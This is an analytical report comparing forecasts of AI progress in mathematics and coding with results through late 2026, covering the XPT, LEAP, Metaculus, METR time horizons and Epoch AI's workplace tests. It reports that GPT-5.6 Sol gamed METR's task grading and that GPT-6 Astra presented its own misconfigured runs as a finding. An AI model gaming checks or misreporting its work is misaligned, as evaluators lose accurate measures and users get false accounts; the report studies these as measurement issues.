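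The second round also changed Steinhardt's opinion of experts. In 2022, informal conversations had led him to think that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind, but in 2023 the experts who wrote down formal forecasts did better than the generalists. He suspected that effort explained part of the difference, because people think harder about a written forecast with a small reward than about a casual remark. Experts who volunteer to record their forecasts may also be better than average.

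A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites this experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress from 2021 to 2023, with results in the far right tail of their forecasts. This conflates the two rounds. Steinhardt's remark about the far right tail referred to the 2022 results. In 2023, the forecasters who had learned from the Minerva result were close on both benchmarks, though two results are too few to establish that anyone was well calibrated.

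### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022, as news of Minerva was spreading. It covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and its organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

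The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. Participants forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
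| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on progress in language models, so under the Metaculus rule for related questions they count as 1.86 questions, and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. That is decent evidence that the experts understood AI better in 2022, though much weaker than it seems from the table.

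In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt attributes their low forecast to not knowing about Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts in the second stage, after seeing the news and each other's arguments. The experts may have looked better at first only because they heard about Minerva sooner.

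Across all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

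The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. They may just have been more hopeful about technology in general. If so, they did better on AI more because it happened to advance quickly than because of what they knew about it.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both methods do well on those almost automatically, so these results don't show that extrapolation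 would have predicted the AI results.

A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Skill and knowledge clearly helped, but neither was enough to foresee the results in AI.

The organisers had hoped to learn whose warnings about the distant future to trust most, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

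### How much the Olympiad gold showed

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the IMO, just enough for gold. This was the biggest surprise among the outcomes forecast in the XPT, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that it revealed very little new ability.

The argument starts from a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on which the hardest problems rate 50. The five problems the models solved rated 25 or less. The sixth rated 50, and no AI system even found the right answer to it. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, exceptionally hard one, so there were no problems of intermediate difficulty to show how far the models could go. Google had already announced in May that one of its systems had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national Olympiad.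 AlphaProof, an earlier Google system built for formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

Epoch AI also reviewed the solutions and found that most followed the obvious approach, as a human contestant would. On the first problem, which a person can solve with one geometric insight, the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same step. But their reliability impressed Epoch AI, since they had one attempt at each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

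This is a good argument about what five easy-to-medium problems can show. Later results don't refute it, because the models of July 2025 may have been unable to do much more, and their successors may have learned to over the following year. But it makes the forecasting record look worse. If existing systems could almost do this already, the ability that XPT participants considered so unlikely had arrived even earlier than the medal. The easy paper is also a weak excuse for the forecasters, because the cutoff for gold depends on other contestants' scores and tends to fall when the problems are hard.

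Better reliability may also have mattered more than it sounded. Suppose a system gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time. It will get a 20-step proof right 82% of the time, but a 500-step proof almost never. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 98% and 61%. An improvement that barely affects results in a school contest could therefore determine whether a system succeeds at research. This is only an illustration, since real systems can check and repair their work. In any case, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the medal, and it solved its first Millennium Prize Problem four months after that.

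### What forecasters expected of the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. A solution by 2030 would therefore not count much against the forecast, but the timing was more surprising. If the chance had been the same every year, 20% by the end of 2030 would mean about 4% a year, or roughly 5% by September 2026. Most experts probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, and so would have given a lower probability to such an early date.

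Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter. It requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of success before 2030 and a 7.3% chance that it would take until after January 2070. Only 17 people had contributed, so the figures deserve less weight than LEAP's, but they show that a small group with an incentive to update still put the median date nine years away a month after the unit distance result.

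At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from a solution. OpenAI found one first, but his timing was off by only about two months. He gave no probability, so he deserves little credit for accuracy, but a forecaster who had used his estimate as a median would have been much closer than the panels were.

### Navier–Stokes in September and November

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density they are:

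∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in the fluid after a finite time. Real fluids do not do this, so a blowup would show a limit to what the equations can describe.

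Nobody outside the companies seems to have expected a quick answer from AI. As late as June 11, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) presented new results as challenging AI's promise in this area and pointing to a more human way forward. On September 8, OpenAI announced a blowup. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found it, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

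According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company heard rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set its agents to work on all the open ones, partly because its internal model had just improved sharply. The agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours, so a forecaster who checked the news monthly would have seen no sign of the work in progress.

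For OpenAI's proof, the agents constructed a very particular force f that drives the fluid to blow up. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, written for the Clay Institute in 2000, allows this under option C. But most specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself, with f equal to zero. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports the mathematician Luis Silvestre's view that OpenAI had settled the Clay Institute's problem but left the more important one open. Within two weeks, three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force.

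The unforced case remained open until November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the equations can blow up with no outside force. As Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales as it nears the blowup, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean version, and Tao notes that it follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also proved a blowup for the unforced Euler equations, the same equations with no viscosity (ν = 0).

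AI solved the prize problem as written in September and the version most experts had in mind in November. The dates are only ten weeks apart, so the choice between them hardly affects how wrong the forecasts were. For some of the questions, it matters more who deserves the credit. OpenAI's proof completed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI to advance the same programme for most of a year. They published a blowup for the forced Euler equations a day before OpenAI's announcement, and they are in dispute with the company over what it knew of their work. The AI did mathematics of the highest level, but it started from a human idea about where to look.

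### The Riemann hypothesis

The input to the zeta function is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every input for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate by little more than √x.

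In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s. Three results followed in just over three months.

In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the line at 1/2 from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic's team had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that all of them do. It soon gave up on that and turned to this related problem, where it tried 650 ideas that failed. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was impressed, but he told Howlett in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that he saw "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis." Even 100% would not have been a proof, because a few zeros off the line would make up 0% of an infinite total.

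On October 6 OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number θ less than 1. The error in counting primes up to x is then at most roughly x to the power θ, a weaker bound than √x but far stronger than any proved before. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University explained that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but this one combined known ideas in an unexpected way.

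Alpöge released the full proof, found with Claude, on November 20 in 17 million lines of Lean. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Two further tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the standard statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof will take longer to understand, and Tao ranked it as the least digested of the three results announced that day.

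Maynard's remark in August was about one method, counting zeros on the line, though it now looks like a bad forecast. Alpöge describes the November proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis in a different setting, and his timeline of the work begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6. On that account, the proof did not come from the August method. Maynard may have been entirely right that the method was a dead end, but his judgement had no bearing on how soon somebody would find another, which a forecast has to cover.

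*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof had moved up to about 2035 by the eve of the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many participants rarely update their answers, so the people paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16, four days before the release, so during those days the public forecast still put the proof about nine years away even though it had already been found.

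A median of 2035 doesn't show how unlikely people thought a proof in 2026 was, since someone can give 2026 a 10% chance and still have a median nine years later. The change in the forecast is more informative. It moved at least five years earlier between July and November, so forecasters did respond to the partial results, but in October the remaining gap closed far faster than they had allowed for. Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks.

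Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the implied chance on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low. Forecasters who have just underestimated progress can easily overcorrect, but the outcome of this forecast is not yet known.

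### One surprise or several

The unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the full Riemann hypothesis were all settled within about six months, mostly by unreleased models from two companies. OpenAI attributed its September effort partly to a sudden improvement in one model. These four great mathematical results are perhaps only one or two surprises about AI, because anyone who underestimated how good the models of mid-2026 would be was bound to miss all four.

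The published results are also a selective sample, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and are mostly silent about the others. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem and solved the one whose official wording allowed an easier version. A critic could fairly suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, points out in comments quoted by Mowshowitz that for decades people had named it in advance as the mathematical result to watch for. That makes the November 2026 result stronger evidence of underestimation than any earlier result.

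### Which forecasts have resolved

Some of these forecasts have a final score. Others still await a formal decision, although events have overtaken them.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and 2023 | Resolved |
| XPT on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and IMO gold | Resolved |
| LEAP on a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Overtaken, awaiting recognition by the Clay Institute |
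| Metaculus on a Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI alone | Perhaps overtaken, but the criteria are not yet met |
| Metaculus on the date of a Riemann proof | Overtaken by a certified proof |
| XPT on AGI by 2030 | Open |

Because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, LEAP's question cannot formally resolve in favour of AI before late 2028. The Metaculus question about AI working alone could stay open for longer, because a journal has to publish a proof first and 17 million lines of code don't meet that requirement. Someone also has to decide what "operating independently" means. Alpöge guided Claude towards the right setting for the Riemann proof and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's mathematicians directed their agents, which built on a published human programme. A strict judge could reject both results on this technicality, and the 2035 median might then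 not be proven wrong for a while.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. By the summer, AI was proving dozens of specialised theorems and the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but on a closer look the author found the case more ambiguous.

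## Forecasts and results in writing code

AI overtook the main coding forecasts much as it overtook those about mathematics, in one case within weeks. The size of the errors is harder to measure in coding. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but a figure for coding ability depends on the choice of tasks, how long people took to complete them and what counts as cheating. LEAP's panelists forecast two such figures, a score on competition problems and METR's time horizon.

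### Competition problems with hidden tests

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of problems from programming competitions. For each problem, the AI writes a program, and the graders run it on hidden tests. The program must pass every test, so code that handles only the examples in the problem statement gets no credit.

LEAP's fourth survey, open from November 20 to December 20, 2025, asked about the hardest group of problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much faster progress than the median expert, forecasting a score of 60% or more for 2030.

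The jump looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When LEAP asked its question, the four leading models had solved one each, and the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two. With so few problems, solving five is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the experts' forecast for 2026, but far below their forecast for 2030.

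The same reader noted that the four models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total, and concluded that AI had improved less than the scores suggest. That may be right, but it also makes the forecast look worse. Some existing model could already solve each of the three problems, so one slightly better model might well solve all three and score 20%, which is already more than the experts expected a year later.

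The problems also change every quarter, so a better model can score lower than its predecessor if its problems are harder. LEAP's question uses the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or higher regardless of scores on later sets. Using the best score also gives luck more chances to raise the result. A model with a 25% chance of solving each hard problem has about a 31% chance of solving at least five of the 15 in any one quarterly set, but a 78% chance of doing so at least once in four sets. Forecasters who were thinking of a typical score would therefore have guessed too low even if they had judged AI's abilities correctly. This probably explains only a small part of the forecasting error, because GPT-5.2's score came so early that there had been few chances to get lucky.

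Changing the problems makes it harder for models to solve them from memory. People post solutions after a competition, and a model trained on them may repeat them. The protection is only partial, because the problems used to test GPT-5.2 dated from the third quarter of 2025 and had been public for more than two months when its score appeared.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is easier to picture than a score out of 15 because it is measured in hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases the measure on the idea that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a good predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it, and METR found that it is.

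METR produces the figure in five steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Usually about four people attempt a task.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Times of one, two and four hours give two hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable measured time, so an expert's estimate takes its place.
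3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program marks the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The fourth step uses a logistic curve, on which the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), fall by β each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are zero at 50% and log 4, or about 1.39, at 80%, which gives the 80% horizon:

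h₈₀ = h₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/β)

With METR's average β of about 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

This calculation does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth in METR's chart therefore comes from the results rather than from an assumption in the method. In their reanalysis, they also found that the curve predicts held-out results better if every AI has the same β.

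### Forecasts for the end of 2026

When LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

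The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every 216 days, compared with 209 days for superforecasters and 255 for the public. In January, METR had put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. The panelists may have expected progress to slow, or they may have been using METR's older and better-known figure of seven months.

METR's newest results came out on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

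METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons, which tend to be four to six times as long as the 80% horizons. If this figure is also a 50% horizon, and a working week is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. That is at least twice what any of LEAP's three groups expected by the end of 2026, and roughly what the median expert expected in 2030. This conversion is rough, but even if it overestimates the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly two, the 2026 forecasts would still be too low.

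Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a more accurate forecast. On January 14, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative." The November figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is at Cotra's 80th percentile, so the forecast missed by a fairly ordinary amount, although stronger models have come out since.

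Forecasters have also overestimated progress. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. On those arguments, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

### How fast the horizon doubles

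METR first published a doubling time in March 2025. It was about seven months, for models released from 2019 onwards. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and calculated the figures again:

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
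| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | – |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | – |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Revised, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth after METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, although the models had not changed. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

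The choice of starting year matters even more. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if the doubling time is 196 days, sevenfold if it is 131 days, and 17-fold if it is 89 days. The post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year and predicted it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update, which is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

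Some press reports obscure the acceleration by misstating the doubling time in METR's original chart. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give it as about four months, but it was seven. Four months is close to the January estimate for models since 2023, so a reader of these reports would think the pace had barely changed.

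Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three measures of AI ability, which supports the view that the acceleration is real. These measures were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Part of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so the nearly four doublings between them required little extra ability. Models crossed most of that range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. This exaggerates any trend that starts in 2023 or 2024. The doublings since then have been harder to achieve, which makes their similar pace more impressive.

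### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The longest time-horizon estimates depend on very few tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once an AI passes nearly all the tasks, a handful of results determine the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%.

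The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is the same as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Opus 4.6 was probably better, but the interval includes the possibility of no improvement.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's calculation leaves out people who failed a task, and slow people are more likely to give up or run out of time, so the recorded times may be too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every human time were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

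But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is 30% too short, every AI's horizon is also 30% too short, and the number of days between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. METR would then be underestimating the newest models most. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. For now, the doubling time is a safer basis for a forecast than any single model's horizon.

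Cheating can matter more than any of this. An AI can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks it. Metavert describes a METR report from June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so much that its horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
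| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the AI, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. The estimate is probably too high if attempts with cheating are left out, because an AI has more reason to cheat on tasks it can't do.

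Models may also have seen some of the tasks in training. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, for open-source models, runs them only through providers that do not retain data. This reduces the risk for the private tasks but not for the public ones. Comparing an AI's results on public and private tasks of the same length would show how much memorization helps.

### Clean tasks and real work

Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of just running tests on it. Code that passes every test can still be poorly organised and hard to maintain.

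Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI models' time horizons are far longer on benchmarks than on real work. Using figures OpenAI and Google have published on their models' performance on internal work, Naam compares the 80% horizons on that work with those implied by the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model on September 1, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

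These ratios are less reliable than they look because Naam infers the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than taking them from METR measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would affect an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. For example, if an AI had a 50% horizon of eight hours on tasks like METR's, its 80% horizon would be about 97 minutes. If 15% of its tasks at work were impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password, the 80% horizon would fall to about 20 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

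For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing. If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, it would be about 22 months behind at 131 days per doubling, and benchmark forecasts would still give useful warning. If AI is improving more slowly at real work, benchmark forecasts will become less informative over time. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. METR's comparison of different domains suggests otherwise, since it found similar exponential growth in each, only at different levels. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle whether the gap is growing, but there is little doubt that it exists, since OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

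METR has begun to test judgement directly. In one new task, AI models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. The two findings on evaluation design seem to conflict unless METR's bar is lower than real usefulness. Even so, they suggest that AI is improving at this work too, from a much lower starting point. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

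### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In an earlier attempt, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to AI. It failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

In the larger version, each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. They count this as a failure. At that rate, someone would still have to find and fix seven problems in a task with 20 requirements. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest, so the models are not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job.

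The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic test could have confirmed that the code ran correctly without catching this mistake. On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

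Epoch AI tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone who had forecast that index perfectly could still have been wrong about whether its top models were ready to do Epoch AI's work.

This evidence comes from one organisation with an unusual kind of work, and its staff wrote the requirements and graded the results. Epoch AI does not seem hostile to AI, though, since it hands over work when a model is good enough. It removed the task of making basic charts after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that AI has mastered also keeps the average score down, so the score could stay near 65% while AI took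 over more of the work.

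## Forecasts that were accurate or too high

A survey that forecast AI performance in 2025 was almost exactly right on two of its five benchmarks and too high on the best-known coding benchmark. Progress has so far been slower than in the scenario AI 2027, in which AI coders overtake people within two years. Forecasts of how much AI would help at work have also often been too high, though revenue forecasts are a large exception.

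### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

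Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They expected much faster progress than LEAP's panel did, so their results are weak evidence of how well a typical expert would have done.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
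|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a better solution can score above 1. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but the corrected result is nearly 13 points above the median forecast. OSWorld's makers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so respondents were partly forecasting a different test from the one used for the result.

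The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The 40% in the table pools the two groups, whose errors offset each other. The later group also started from a high figure, since o3 never scored above 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests, which decided the result.

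The RE-Bench result is also somewhat uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

The ranges people gave are better evidence of skill. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 respondents added a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within about 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, very close to the 80% expected with good calibration. However, adding a range was optional, so those who did may have been more careful than other respondents, and five results from one year are limited evidence.

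### Why the medians missed

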